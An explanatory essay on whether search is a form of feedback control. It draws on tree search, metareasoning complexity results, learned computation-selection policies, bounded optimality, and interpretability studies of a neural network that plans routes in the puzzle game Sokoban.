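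A program that chose where to search next by the estimate alone would be closer to a thermostat but sometimes a worse route planner. If the road from the bridge to the airport were 9 km long, this program would still take it, because the bridge is nearer the airport in a straight line, and return an 11 km route. A\* would find the same route, but it would then check the tunnel, which might be shorter, and return the 8 km route.

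*Searching for Search* treats the evaluation function as the goal in Monte Carlo tree search. UCT ranks moves by their simulation scores, but it has no target score for the best move. The value-of-information search does have a threshold known in advance, since it stops when the expected benefit of another computation falls to the cost of that computation. This comparison measures whether more searching is worthwhile, not how far the current choice is from the best one. As the two-option example showed, a myopic search can calculate a benefit of zero even when further computation would be worthwhile.

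The stopping rule also makes recovery harder. Suppose that, in the program that had simulated twenty games with moves A, B and C, someone changes C's record from no wins in three games to nine wins in ten. C's estimated win rate rises to 0.83. One loss would lower it only to 0.77, and one win for A or B would still leave that move's estimate far below C's. Because no single game could change the choice, the value-of-information search stops immediately and plays C, which is probably the worst of the three.

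UCT has no stopping rule, so it continues sampling. It samples C next because C now has the highest score, and if C loses that game and the next, it samples B. Each further game with C reduces the effect of the false record on C's average, although C would have to lose six in a row before its average fell below A's. With only ten games left, UCT might run out of games before that happens. UCT can recover because it samples the same move repeatedly, which A\* does not do with roads. The value-of-information search uses less computation because it skips computations that seem unlikely to matter, but this also prevents it from detecting errors in its records.

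### How much the definition decides

If feedback control requires only that steps depend on results, five of the seven methods qualify, and so does almost every search that people use on large problems. People who regard search as control are therefore right about nearly all practical cases. The same methods qualify if the requirement about cost is added. But enumeration and the program that tested its three moves in strict rotation are also searches, and they don't meet even the weakest definition.

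Of the seven searches, only gradient descent clearly meets the strictest definition. It also depends least on comparing candidates. Flint's program calculates (*x*² − 2)² at every step but never uses the result. It doesn't check whether the new estimate is better than the old one, and it returns the last estimate, not the best. Other methods of local improvement fall in between. For example, simulated annealing compares two scores to decide whether to keep each change.

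A system can also meet the strict requirements without being a search. The thermostat meets them all but generates no candidates. *Searching for Search* raises a similar problem with trying to find search inside neural networks by looking for convergence. An image classifier takes in a vast range of pictures, including their irrelevant detail, and narrows each one down layer by layer until nearly all the probability is on one label. This resembles movement from a broad basin to a small target, but few people would call it a search for the label.

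Strict feedback control and search therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. The claim that search is nothing more than feedback control is false for enumeration under all four definitions. For most other methods, it is plausible only under the weak definitions.

### A set point that moves with the search

The visit-tracking rule of Danihelka and colleagues always visits the move furthest below its target share of the visits, so it recovers if someone tampers with the counts. In the earlier example, three moves had target shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and had received 4, 3 and 1 visits. Suppose someone changes the third move's count from 1 to 11 without changing the value estimates. If the targets stay the same, the rule then gives about 36 visits to the other two moves before the third move's share is back to 0.2.

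The targets usually change. With the original counts, the rule visits the third move next. The counts become 4, 3 and 2, and the shares, again calculated with one added to the total, become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The third move is now exactly at its target. If the targets were fixed, the next visit would go to the first move, which is 0.1 below its target.

But the visit also evaluated the third move. Suppose the result raised that move's estimated value enough to increase its target share from 0.2 to 0.35. The shares have to add up to 1, so the other two targets fall to about 0.41 and 0.24.

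| Move | Share of visits | Old target | Old shortfall | New target | New shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The third move is now the furthest behind its target, so the rule visits it again. The last visit closed the earlier gap, but it also changed the target, as if heating a room also changed the thermostat's setting.

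Moving set points are common in control engineering. In cascade control, one controller adjusts the set point of another. For example, a controller for the temperature of a room might set the target temperature for the water in the radiators, while a second controller keeps the water at that temperature. Someone who regards search as control could describe the visit-tracking rule as the inner controller of such a pair.

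The outer controller in a cascade usually has a set point too, such as the 65°F that the householder chose. In the tree search, the calculation of the target shares takes the outer controller's place. It sets each move's target by comparing the move with its rivals, and no one has to specify how good the best move should be. The inner loop is still feedback control on a fairly strict definition.

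## Whether guiding a search well takes another search

The visit-tracking rule sets its target shares with a short calculation that compares the moves. Choosing better what to examine might take a longer calculation, and choosing best might take a search of its own. In that case, describing a search as a controller leaves another search to explain, inside the controller. The description explains more if a simple rule can guide a search almost as well as any other method.

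### Deciding how to decide

Suppose the program with moves A, B and C has time for ten more simulated games, and working out which game would be most useful takes half as long as playing one. If the program does this before every game, it can play only six. Working out whether six well-chosen games are better than ten haphazard ones also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work that out.

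The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967 with the example of a bet on a distant digit of π. Expected utility theory requires the bettor to act on everything that follows from what they know, so they must compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) counts the resulting regress, in which each decision about how to decide requires another, among the paradoxes facing reasoners with limited powers. In daily life people stop the regress after a few steps. According to *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), the difficulty is to explain what would make stopping there rational.

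*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) examines this problem in economics. Economists sometimes model people with limited reasoning power as using the best decision procedure, after allowing for the effort it takes. This seems inconsistent, because someone who can't find the best action is unlikely to find the best procedure for choosing one. Adding a procedure for choosing procedures only repeats the difficulty.

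In Lipman's example, someone can take either $100 or an amount that depends on a 500-digit number: $0 if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The number determines which choice is better, but the person doesn't yet know whether it's prime. They could try to compute the answer or buy a book of algorithms, but they may not be sure that their calculator can handle the problem or that the book would help.

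Lipman builds these options in levels. The lowest level contains only the two actions. The next adds every procedure that performs some computations and then picks an action based on the results. The person is uncertain about what resources these procedures require and how well they work, so another level adds ways to reduce that uncertainty, and so on. The regress ends if some set of options already includes every way of reducing the uncertainty about its members.

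One level for every whole number is still not enough in general. A procedure could begin with a computation that first appears at level 1, continue with one from level 2, then one from level 3, and so on. Such a procedure belongs to no finite level, so it is a new option once all the finite levels are complete. Lipman therefore continues the construction with ordinal numbers, which extend counting past all the whole numbers. He assumes that each computation can draw on only a limited number of levels, and each procedure can produce only a limited number of different histories. From these limits, he proves that a long enough sequence of levels reaches a point where no new options appear.

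At that point, the person takes the option that seems best, without further calculation. An economist can then consistently model someone with limited reasoning power as choosing optimally, because the choice is optimal only according to that person's impressions, which may be badly wrong. The proof takes these impressions as given and does not construct the final set of options. The economist, not the person choosing, works through the levels. Lipman's result removes a logical objection to the theory, but it gives programmers no rule for selecting computations.

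A working program has to end the regress at some point. It can apply a fixed rule that takes little compute, such as the UCB1 formula, or follow a policy worked out before the run. Its designer can also look for the complete program that gets the best results, rather than asking whether each decision about computation is optimal.

### How hard the best choice can be

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no fast rule can always pick the best computation. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and it is NP-complete if its own solutions are also quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

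Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, first consider how to divide time among several anytime algorithms. In their example, a newspaper company has five hours of computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it can predict exactly how much it will save in each city for any amount of that time. The best plan spends three hours on one city and two on another, for a saving of 2.5. With a sixth hour, the best plan changes completely, and the company should spend all six hours on the third city, for a saving of 4.

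Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, even when each performance profile consists of straight segments. They translate the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, into this one. An item of weight *c* and value *v* becomes an algorithm that achieves nothing for *c* steps and then gains one unit per step until it reaches *v*.

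The proof depends on these flat stretches. If returns to computing time diminish throughout, a fast method exists for dividing the time. The result is also only that the problem is weakly NP-complete, so a method might still be fast when the numbers involved are small.

The next problem is closer to choosing among A, B and C. A robot can dig at one of three sites, or it can choose not to dig, which is worth 1. The first site has a 1/8 chance of holding gold, worth 5. The second has an even chance of holding silver, worth 3, and the third has an even chance of holding copper, worth 2. The tests for silver and copper are always right and take 3 and 2 units of time, respectively. The test for gold takes 2 units and is right 14 times out of 15.

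With 5 units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, because a positive result would raise the value of the gold site to 3.33, just above the 3 from silver. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. This plan is worth 2.28 on average, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that begins with copper and 2.23 for the best that begins with gold.

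With many options, even finding the right first test is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for options that allow at most one test, with two possible results and values of only −1, 0 or 1. But their proof uses tests that take different amounts of time, so it does not directly apply to a program whose simulated games all take about the same time.

In the third problem, the agent asks a limited number of questions to find out what situation it is in. A robot stands at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A mistake would destroy the robot, so it acts only if it is certain. It can ask these questions:

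- Is it inside a building? If the gap is a staircase, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Otherwise the answer is no.
- Does a dropped object make a sound on landing? The answer is yes for a staircase, no for a canyon, and equally likely to be either for a hole.
- Can it walk around the gap? The answer is no for a canyon and equally likely to be either for the other two.

If the robot can ask only one question, it should ask whether it is indoors, since no other question can settle the matter alone. If it can ask two, it should start by dropping an object. If it hears a sound, it should then ask whether it is indoors, and otherwise whether it can walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the other questions. A myopic rule would give dropping the object a value of zero, even though it is the best first step.

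Conitzer and Sandholm prove that planning such questions is NP-hard even when each question has only one possible answer in each situation. If answers can vary, as they do here, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

These results concern the hardest cases of exact problems, and Conitzer and Sandholm do not present them as an argument against controlling computation. The results make it very unlikely that a quick formula could always be the best controller, but they do not show how close one can come.

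### Planning while the world moves

While a drone plans its route, it must either use power to stay in place or let the wind carry it. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a decision process whose state combines the state of the world with the complete internal state of the planning program. At each step, the agent can either think, which advances the planner by one instruction while the world changes as it would if the agent did nothing, or take the action that the planner currently recommends. The aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost.

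Lin and colleagues prove that if the original problem is of this goal-reaching kind, and the planner eventually finishes with a policy certain to reach the goal, then the combined problem is of the same kind. An optimal policy therefore needs only the current combined state, not the history. They also prove that solving the combined problem takes time at most polynomial in the time needed to run the planner to completion, and that the problem is P-complete, meaning that it can be solved in polynomial time but is as hard as any problem that can.

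This is compatible with the results of Conitzer and Sandholm, because they measure difficulty against the length of a compact description of the problem, while Lin and colleagues measure it against the planner's running time, which may already be enormous.

The proof also shows why the exact method is useless in practice. The method runs the planner to the end, records every internal state, and combines each one with every state of the world. A grid with 10,000 positions and a planner that passes through a million internal states produce ten billion combined states. By then the planner has already found its final answer, so it is too late to save time by planning less. Because choosing when to think takes noticeably longer than solving the original problem, the agent also has to decide how much time to give to that choice, which restarts the regress.

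Lin and colleagues therefore use a myopic rule. Their planner keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action, lowers these limits as it runs, and recommends the action with the lowest limit. The rule assumes that each limit's next drop will be some fraction of its last one. This fraction is the same for every action and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose the recommended action has a limit of 50, which last fell by 4, and another action has a limit of 52, which last fell by 12. The second action will have the lower limit if the fraction is more than 1/4. Being able to switch lowers the expected cost by 2.25, averaged over all the fractions. If the world doesn't change while the agent plans, another round of planning is worthwhile when its cost is less than 2.25. The time this calculation takes grows only linearly with the number of actions.

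Lin and colleagues tested the rule on a 100 × 100 grid with winds, averaging over 1,000 runs. In the simplest version, the agent stayed in place while thinking, and its initial policy incurred about ten times the penalty of the best possible one. The rule beat every simpler method at all the penalties for thinking and acting they tried. One of those methods planned for a fixed amount at the start, and the rule beat it even when the best amount was chosen in hindsight. The rule also did well when thinking and acting carried very high penalties at the starting point, because it moved the agent away before planning further.

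The myopic rule gained little when the wind carried the agent away from the goal as it planned. One to three rounds of planning at the start were then nearly optimal, but the rule sometimes kept the agent planning as it drifted into unfamiliar positions. Looking further ahead had performed poorly in the experiments so far, because the program had to predict the results of several rounds of planning. Each prediction relied on the one before, so errors accumulated.

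### A formula with learned weights

A program can avoid much of this calculation if someone prepares the policy before the run. In *Learning to select computations*, Frederick Callaway, Sayan Gul and colleagues do this with Bayesian metalevel policy search, which reduces the policy to one formula with a few adjustable weights.

The formula relies on two limits for the value of information, with the myopic value as the lower limit and the value of perfect information as the upper limit. The best sequence of computations must have a value between the two, as long as more computation never makes the expected choice worse.

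The upper limit can be far too high if the problem has many unknown quantities and only a few of them matter. Callaway and colleagues therefore add the value of perfect information about only the quantities that a computation bears on. For a simulated game with B, this is the value of learning B's exact win rate and nothing more. The score of a computation is

*w*₁ × (myopic value) + *w*₂ × (value of perfect information) + *w*₃ × (value of perfect information about the relevant part) − *w*₄ × (cost).

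The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because one computation may lead to others that also use resources. The program performs the computation with the highest score and stops when no score is positive.

The earlier example with one known and one unknown option shows how this can correct the myopic rule. After one failed simulation, the myopic value is zero, but perfect information is worth 1/24 (about 0.042). After two failures, it is worth 1/64 (about 0.016). If each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, the optimal policy continues after one failure and stops after two. With a weight of 1 on that deduction, the formula gives the correct decision in both cases for any weight on perfect information between 0.24 and 0.64. It does so without evaluating any sequence of future simulations.

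Callaway and colleagues compared the method with other policies on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the program can draw up to 29 samples before predicting which of two outcomes is more likely. It gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. The learned policy scored at most 5.2% below the optimal one. Where more than one sample was worth drawing, it beat the myopic policy by 20% on average.

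They also fitted a similar formula to the exact value of a computation in this problem. With a penalty of 0.001 per sample, the formula gave more weight to the value of perfect information than to the myopic value, but with a penalty of 0.1 it gave all the weight to the myopic value. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the myopic policy falls furthest behind when the penalty for computation is small.

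In the second problem, the program chose among two to five options with unknown success rates after running at most 24 simulations. In the third, it planned a route down a branching tree in which every node had a hidden reward of 1 or −1, and it could reveal these rewards one at a time, each for a deduction from its score. The table gives average scores after deductions for computation, with the scores for trees divided by the number of steps in the route.

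| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Learned formula | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | Not tested |
| As much computation as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The optimal policy scored 0.660 in the choice among options. In trees with two or three steps, the learned formula scored 0.367 and the optimal policy 0.373. Calculating the optimal policy for larger trees would have taken more than six hours. The deep Q-network, a general-purpose neural network that learns by trial and error, did worse than the formula despite training on more than 200,000 problems.

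When each computation concerned only one option, the formula nearly matched the blinkered policy, which does look ahead. In trees, one reward affects every route that passes through it, so Callaway and colleagues had to adapt the blinkered policy, and the formula outperformed the adapted version. These are small artificial problems, but in all of them a weighted sum came close to the best policy that could be calculated.

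Callaway and colleagues also tested whether the method is still worth using when its own computing time is counted. In the test problem, a tornado is approaching and an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. Each computer simulation shows whether one city would suffer serious damage, and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20, so evacuating is better if the probability of serious damage exceeds 5%.

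Each city starts with a probability of 10%. One reassuring simulation lowers it to 5%, where evacuating and not evacuating are equally good, so a single simulation has a myopic value of zero. Two reassuring simulations lower it to 3.3%, and the manager then saves 0.33 by not evacuating. Both simulations are reassuring 85.5% of the time, so a pair is worth about 0.28.

Choosing a simulation with the formula took about 1 millisecond for 10 cities and 3 milliseconds for 30. Even when Callaway and colleagues allowed 3.6 seconds per choice, this overhead reduced the number of simulations by at most one. The formula led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, however long each simulation took. Larger problems are harder for the method because calculating the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknown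 quantities.

### When planning the next evaluation pays

The same trade-off arises in Bayesian optimization, which is designed for functions that take a long time to evaluate. The program fits a probability model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next point. A one-step rule picks the point that looks most useful by itself, while a look-ahead rule also takes into account which points the program might evaluate afterward, depending on the result.

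The computation needed to look ahead grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a program considers 100 points and 10 possible results for each, it has 1,000 combinations to examine for one step, a million for two and a billion for three. As described earlier, Toussaint considered the small gain from planning two evaluations together a reason not to do it.

Demski drew a similar conclusion in a comment on his essay. Planning a search can help in the same way as planning a series of experiments, since the most informative question in the long run may not be the most informative one now. But he observed that most optimization algorithms don't plan this way, and that planning usually took more time than it saved, judging by the research at the time.

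Whether looking ahead saves time depends on how long each evaluation takes. If looking ahead adds a minute to each choice and reduces the number of evaluations by a tenth, it saves time only when each evaluation takes more than nine minutes. A simulated board game takes a tiny fraction of a second, so a program that plays thousands of them needs a rule that takes very little time to compute. A tornado simulation takes at least 15 minutes, so more elaborate planning could easily be worthwhile.

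Work from 2026 weakens Demski's conclusion for cases where the planning is done beforehand. Budd and colleagues' learned controller beat a myopic one at deciding when a robot should plan, and it took later opportunities to plan into account. But it had learned to do this through practice and did not have to search through those opportunities during the run. The result does not show that planning a search in detail while it is running is now worthwhile in general.

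### How people choose what to think about

Human chess players examine far fewer positions than computers do. The Deep Blue computer evaluated 200 million positions per second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. Callaway and colleagues cite an estimate that Kasparov evaluated about three per second. They attribute such efficiency to selective thinking and suggest that people learn from experience which computations are worthwhile. The chess comparison alone can't establish this, because Kasparov may also have judged each position much better than Deep Blue did.

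Experiments on planning provide more direct evidence about the rules people can use. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) began with policies that a computer had learned for deciding which information to look up before acting. Under such a policy, someone choosing an investment might compare expected returns first, then check other details only for the most promising options. The learned policies were too complicated for people to follow, so the researchers wrote a program to simplify them.

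The program collects many examples of a policy's decisions and groups similar ones. It then looks for the largest set of groups that a simple and effective rule can describe. The rule lists alternative sets of conditions, such as "look up this item if it has one property and lacks another, or if it has a third". Skirzyński and colleagues turned these rules into flowcharts.

In three large experiments, each with a different type of planning problem, people planned better and made better decisions with the flowcharts. In a fourth experiment, flowcharts helped more than training with feedback on performance. Despite a lifetime of practice at making decisions, the participants evidently had not been choosing what to look up in the best way. But they could follow a better rule once they were given one, so good control of a search can be easy to carry out even when it is hard to discover.

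### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by changing what has to be optimal. An agent with what they call metalevel rationality performs the best possible computations before each decision. They consider this standard seldom useful, because selecting the computations also takes time and is often harder than the original decision. They propose bounded optimality instead, which applies to complete programs:

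*l*\* = the program *l*, among those that machine *M* can run, with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

Here *V* is the average value of the results that the program achieves on that machine in a given set of environments **E**. Because any time the program spends choosing computations, or choosing how to choose them, delays its actions, *V* already reflects that time, and no further level has to be accounted for separately.

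A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory plays tournament chess. Its memory holds about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits but is still finite. The definition does not specify whether the best program searches, follows stored rules or does some of each.

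Russell and Subramanian compare their method with optimal control, the branch of engineering that looks for the best controller. Engineers in that field usually treat the controller as responding instantly. This is reasonable for a thermostat, which needs almost no time to compare two temperatures. But when a program controls a search, the time it spends on control reduces the time left for searching.

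They find the best programs for a simplified machine that sorts mail. The machine has three rules for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. It can run several in turn and use the best result it has when the next letter arrives. If the next letter is due in exactly ten seconds, it should run only the 7-second rule.

If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the 7-second rule has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule is worth 0.25, and no other program does better. This program runs the two rules in a fixed order until it finishes or the next letter arrives, without making any decisions about its own computation.

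For more complicated machines, Russell and Subramanian relax the standard. They call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, with some fixed increase in the machine's speed or memory, its worst results would be at least as good as any other program's on the original machine in every sufficiently complex environment. The doubling schedule for contract algorithms, described earlier, can meet this standard without being designed for a particular deadline.

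The definition leaves out the work of finding the program, which the designer does rather than the finished machine. The mail sorter could run its rules in 15 different sequences, each using one or more rules and repeating none. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one of the best sequences always runs its rules in order of increasing quality, which leaves seven for the designer to compare.

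The same is true of learned controllers. Callaway and colleagues found the weights in their formula by Bayesian optimization, which tried sets of weights, scored each on simulated problems and kept the best. For the problem of deciding when to stop sampling, this took 500 rounds of 2,500 simulated problems each. The controller calculates a weighted sum when it runs, but an earlier search selected the weights. That search also needed a rule for choosing which weights to try next, which its designers supplied in advance.

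## What networks that learned to plan show

In most of the programs described so far, a designer wrote one part to generate and score candidates and another to decide what to examine next. Some neural networks have learned to plan without anyone writing either part. If search is more than feedback control, such a network should still contain several candidates and some way of comparing them. If it contains only one plan, which it keeps correcting, it works more like the missile than the chess program. It might also contain no plan at all and rely on stored heuristics that link familiar situations to good moves.

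### What a learned search might look like

*Searching for Search* points out that a learned search may never list a whole solution, which makes it hard to know what to look for inside a network. Chess masters remember positions in chunks, such as a familiar group of pawns, and lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. People also search among constraints, as when a chess player looks for threats that any successful plan has to deal with. Someone who looked inside such a player for complete, scored lines of play might not find any.

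Wentworth (2022) uses the example of planning a trip to the grocery store in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. Most people first look for a gap in their calendar, because free time is scarce, and then choose a store near wherever they will be, because stores are plentiful. With 20 possible times, 12 stores and 5 routes, there are 1,200 complete plans, but someone who chooses the time, store and route one by one considers at most 37 options. A commenter objected that finding the gap still means going through the options. Wentworth replied that this is fine for a small problem, and that most of the work is breaking the large problem into small ones.

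Being "search-like" may therefore be a matter of degree. One possible measure is the share of a method's work that goes into evaluating candidates. On realistic problems, A\* and gradient descent may evaluate millions of candidates, while a person might consider a few dozen. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, is at the far end because it evaluates none. Given *x* + *y* = 5 and *x* − *y* = 1, it combines the equations to get 2*x* = 6, so *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. By contrast, testing every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 5 could take 36 attempts.

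In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Oliver Sourbut said that a similar method, matrix inversion, is not search proper. Sourbut regards it as a powerful heuristic that proposes an answer without evaluating it against anything. The evaluation happens earlier, when someone considers whether the method suits the problem, which may have too many dimensions.

A definition of search broad enough to cover all these methods would give researchers little idea of what to look for in a network, and a narrow one would miss most of the methods. It may be easier to look for the separate steps of a search: generating options, evaluating them, eliminating some and choosing among the rest.

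Researchers usually study a network's internal numbers with a probe, a simple formula trained to predict some fact from them. *Searching for Search* notes that a probe for the safety of a chess king may really detect how many pieces are on the board. A probe may also find nothing only because the network stores the information in another form. Researchers therefore also change the internal numbers and check whether the network's behavior changes as expected.

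### A network that pauses before it pushes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learns the game by trial and error, with no built-in search or model of the rules. DRC holds a set of numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, it passes them through three layers three times and carries the results over to the next move.

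In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC network and used a probe to read which way it would push a box from each square. The probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When they altered the network's internal numbers to make the probe read a different direction, the box went that way 49% of the time. At least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases, so the network holds a plan and acts on it.

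The network also has an odd habit. Sometimes the player walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on levels of medium difficulty, most of them starting within the first five steps. They suspected that the loops gave the network time to compute, and several tests supported this:

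- On hard levels, plans were worse than usual at the start of a loop, scoring 51 out of 100 for accuracy compared with 68 at similar moments outside loops. They then improved 60% faster than outside loops.
- When the researchers froze the game for six steps at the start but let the network keep computing, about three-quarters of the early loops disappeared.
- When they replaced a loop with a pause of the same length, the next 30 moves were the same in at least 60% of levels.
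- When they trained new networks that could stand still at a lower penalty than moving, the networks stood still more and walked in loops less, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same.

The network has learned a metalevel policy that uses more computation when its plan is poor, but it may not have a separate part for this. A probe for whether the player was in a loop scored only 31 out of 100, so the player may simply loop while no plan is strong enough to produce a push.

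With six extra computing steps at the start, the network solved 6.9% of levels that it had previously failed and failed 2.2% of levels that it had previously solved. In the levels it could solve only with the extra steps, it had previously put the first box on a target about four steps too early. This looks like the myopic policy's mistake of stopping too soon, but longer pauses would rarely have helped during training, because the network solves 99.3% of levels like those it trained on, compared with 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels.

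Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, which they define as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They saw plans change over time but found no sign of two plans present at once or of a value attached to each plan. The number of extra steps a level needed was also only weakly related to how many positions A\* expanded to solve it. This evidence suggests that the network holds one plan and steadily corrects it, much as a feedback controller would, though the evidence is mainly that probes failed to find signs of search.

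Being able to read a network's plans with a probe does not show that the network corrects them from move to move. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network with no memory between moves. A probe could read its plans about as accurately as those of the network with memory, but the memoryless network worked out each plan from scratch before every move, so extra steps brought no improvement.

### Plans that researchers can read and change

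In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read the plans of another DRC network after each pass through its layers. The network extended routes forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, often building several routes at once. In one level, it first planned to push a box to a target through a short corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could not have reached another box or got behind the first one to keep pushing it. A few passes later, the plan used a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one.

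To test whether these plans guide behavior, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes. They altered the network's internal numbers to mark the short path as unused and the long path as the one to take. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long path and still solved the level 98.8% of the time. Random changes of similar size achieved this 28% of the time. In 200 levels where a box could take a short or a long route, the success rates were 81% and 4%.

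Bush and colleagues interpret the network's planning as a search that evaluates routes and rejects bad ones, but a process that holds one plan for each box and repairs it when it fails would produce much the same pictures. They also changed the walls during play, a test that bears on this difference. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network formed another in all five levels they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in some levels but kept the longer route in others.

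A controller that only repairs faults would also behave this way. Its error would be the gap between a box's route and a target. Once the route is complete, that gap is zero, and the appearance of a better route would not change it. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and needing no further search. This explanation is also compatible with search, since A\* returns its first complete route and would not consider a road that opened afterwards.

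### How the weights extend a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by examining the weights of the 2024 network. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, each matching the layout of the board. In some grids, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. The researchers identified 59 grids that hold parts of the plan. When they erased what these grids had carried over from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by about 10%.

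The weights build a plan in four ways:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by placing high numbers on squares next to them.
2. Others copy a high number to the next square in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner. Each layer can extend a route by one square.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same copying weights carry back along the route. This weakens the route until another can grow from an earlier junction.
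4. Where routes in different directions compete for the same square, each reduces the other's number until only the stronger remains.

In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared with similar strength after the first pass, and within the next two moves the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers deleted the weights through which the two directions compete, both routes remained. To test the third mechanism, they forced the negative numbers at a wall to be positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall.

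The network therefore represents several routes at once, checks whether they are feasible and drops all but one. This overturns the tentative 2024 conclusion, at least for the routes of a single box. The network also passes the test that an ordinary thermostat fails, because it contains separate numbers for competing options, and changing those numbers changes what it does.

The network compares routes more crudely than the program with moves A, B and C does. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a memory that already contained most of two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The strength of a route therefore does not reflect its length, although every step lowers the score. The network usually picks short routes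 because it completes them sooner.

Such a race is still a recognized way to search. Breadth-first search, a textbook method, explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on, and returns the first route to reach the goal. It finds a shortest route without comparing the lengths of complete routes. If someone moved its progress markers most of the way along a longer route, it too would return that route.

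Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a real case of what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They liken the strength of each route to an estimate of its value. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The network represents whether a route is feasible, while its preference for short routes exists only in how routes grow, so it fits the definition only in part.

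The network also has no obvious counterpart to the controller that decides what a search examines next. All the routes grow at once, so no choice of which to extend is needed, although the weights favor straight lines over turns. The pause before the first push is the main remnant of that controller. However, the growth of a route meets most of the four requirements for feedback control, since it closes a gap and recovers when a wall blocks it. The same weights generate, evaluate and correct candidates.

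### Telling the readings apart

Stored heuristics explain some of what the network does. When two routes are equally good, fixed differences in the weights break the tie. Moving an obstacle or the player slightly can also change the plan for reasons unrelated to which plan is better. Memorized responses should fail in very unfamiliar levels, but Bush and colleagues found that their network still connected boxes to targets in levels with two extra boxes or no player. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that their network could solve long zigzag levels only up to 15 squares on a side, because its routes faded with distance. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25. A simple rule for extending routes explains this better than stored solutions do.

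The table compares the other two readings on three of the tests.

| Change | Expected if the network compares routes | Expected if it corrects a single route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall blocks the planned route | Switches to another route | Repairs the route | New route in the five levels shown |
| A shorter route opens | Switches, if still comparing | Keeps the old route | Switched in some levels |
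| Researchers delete the weights that make directions compete | Several routes remain | One route remains | Both routes remained |

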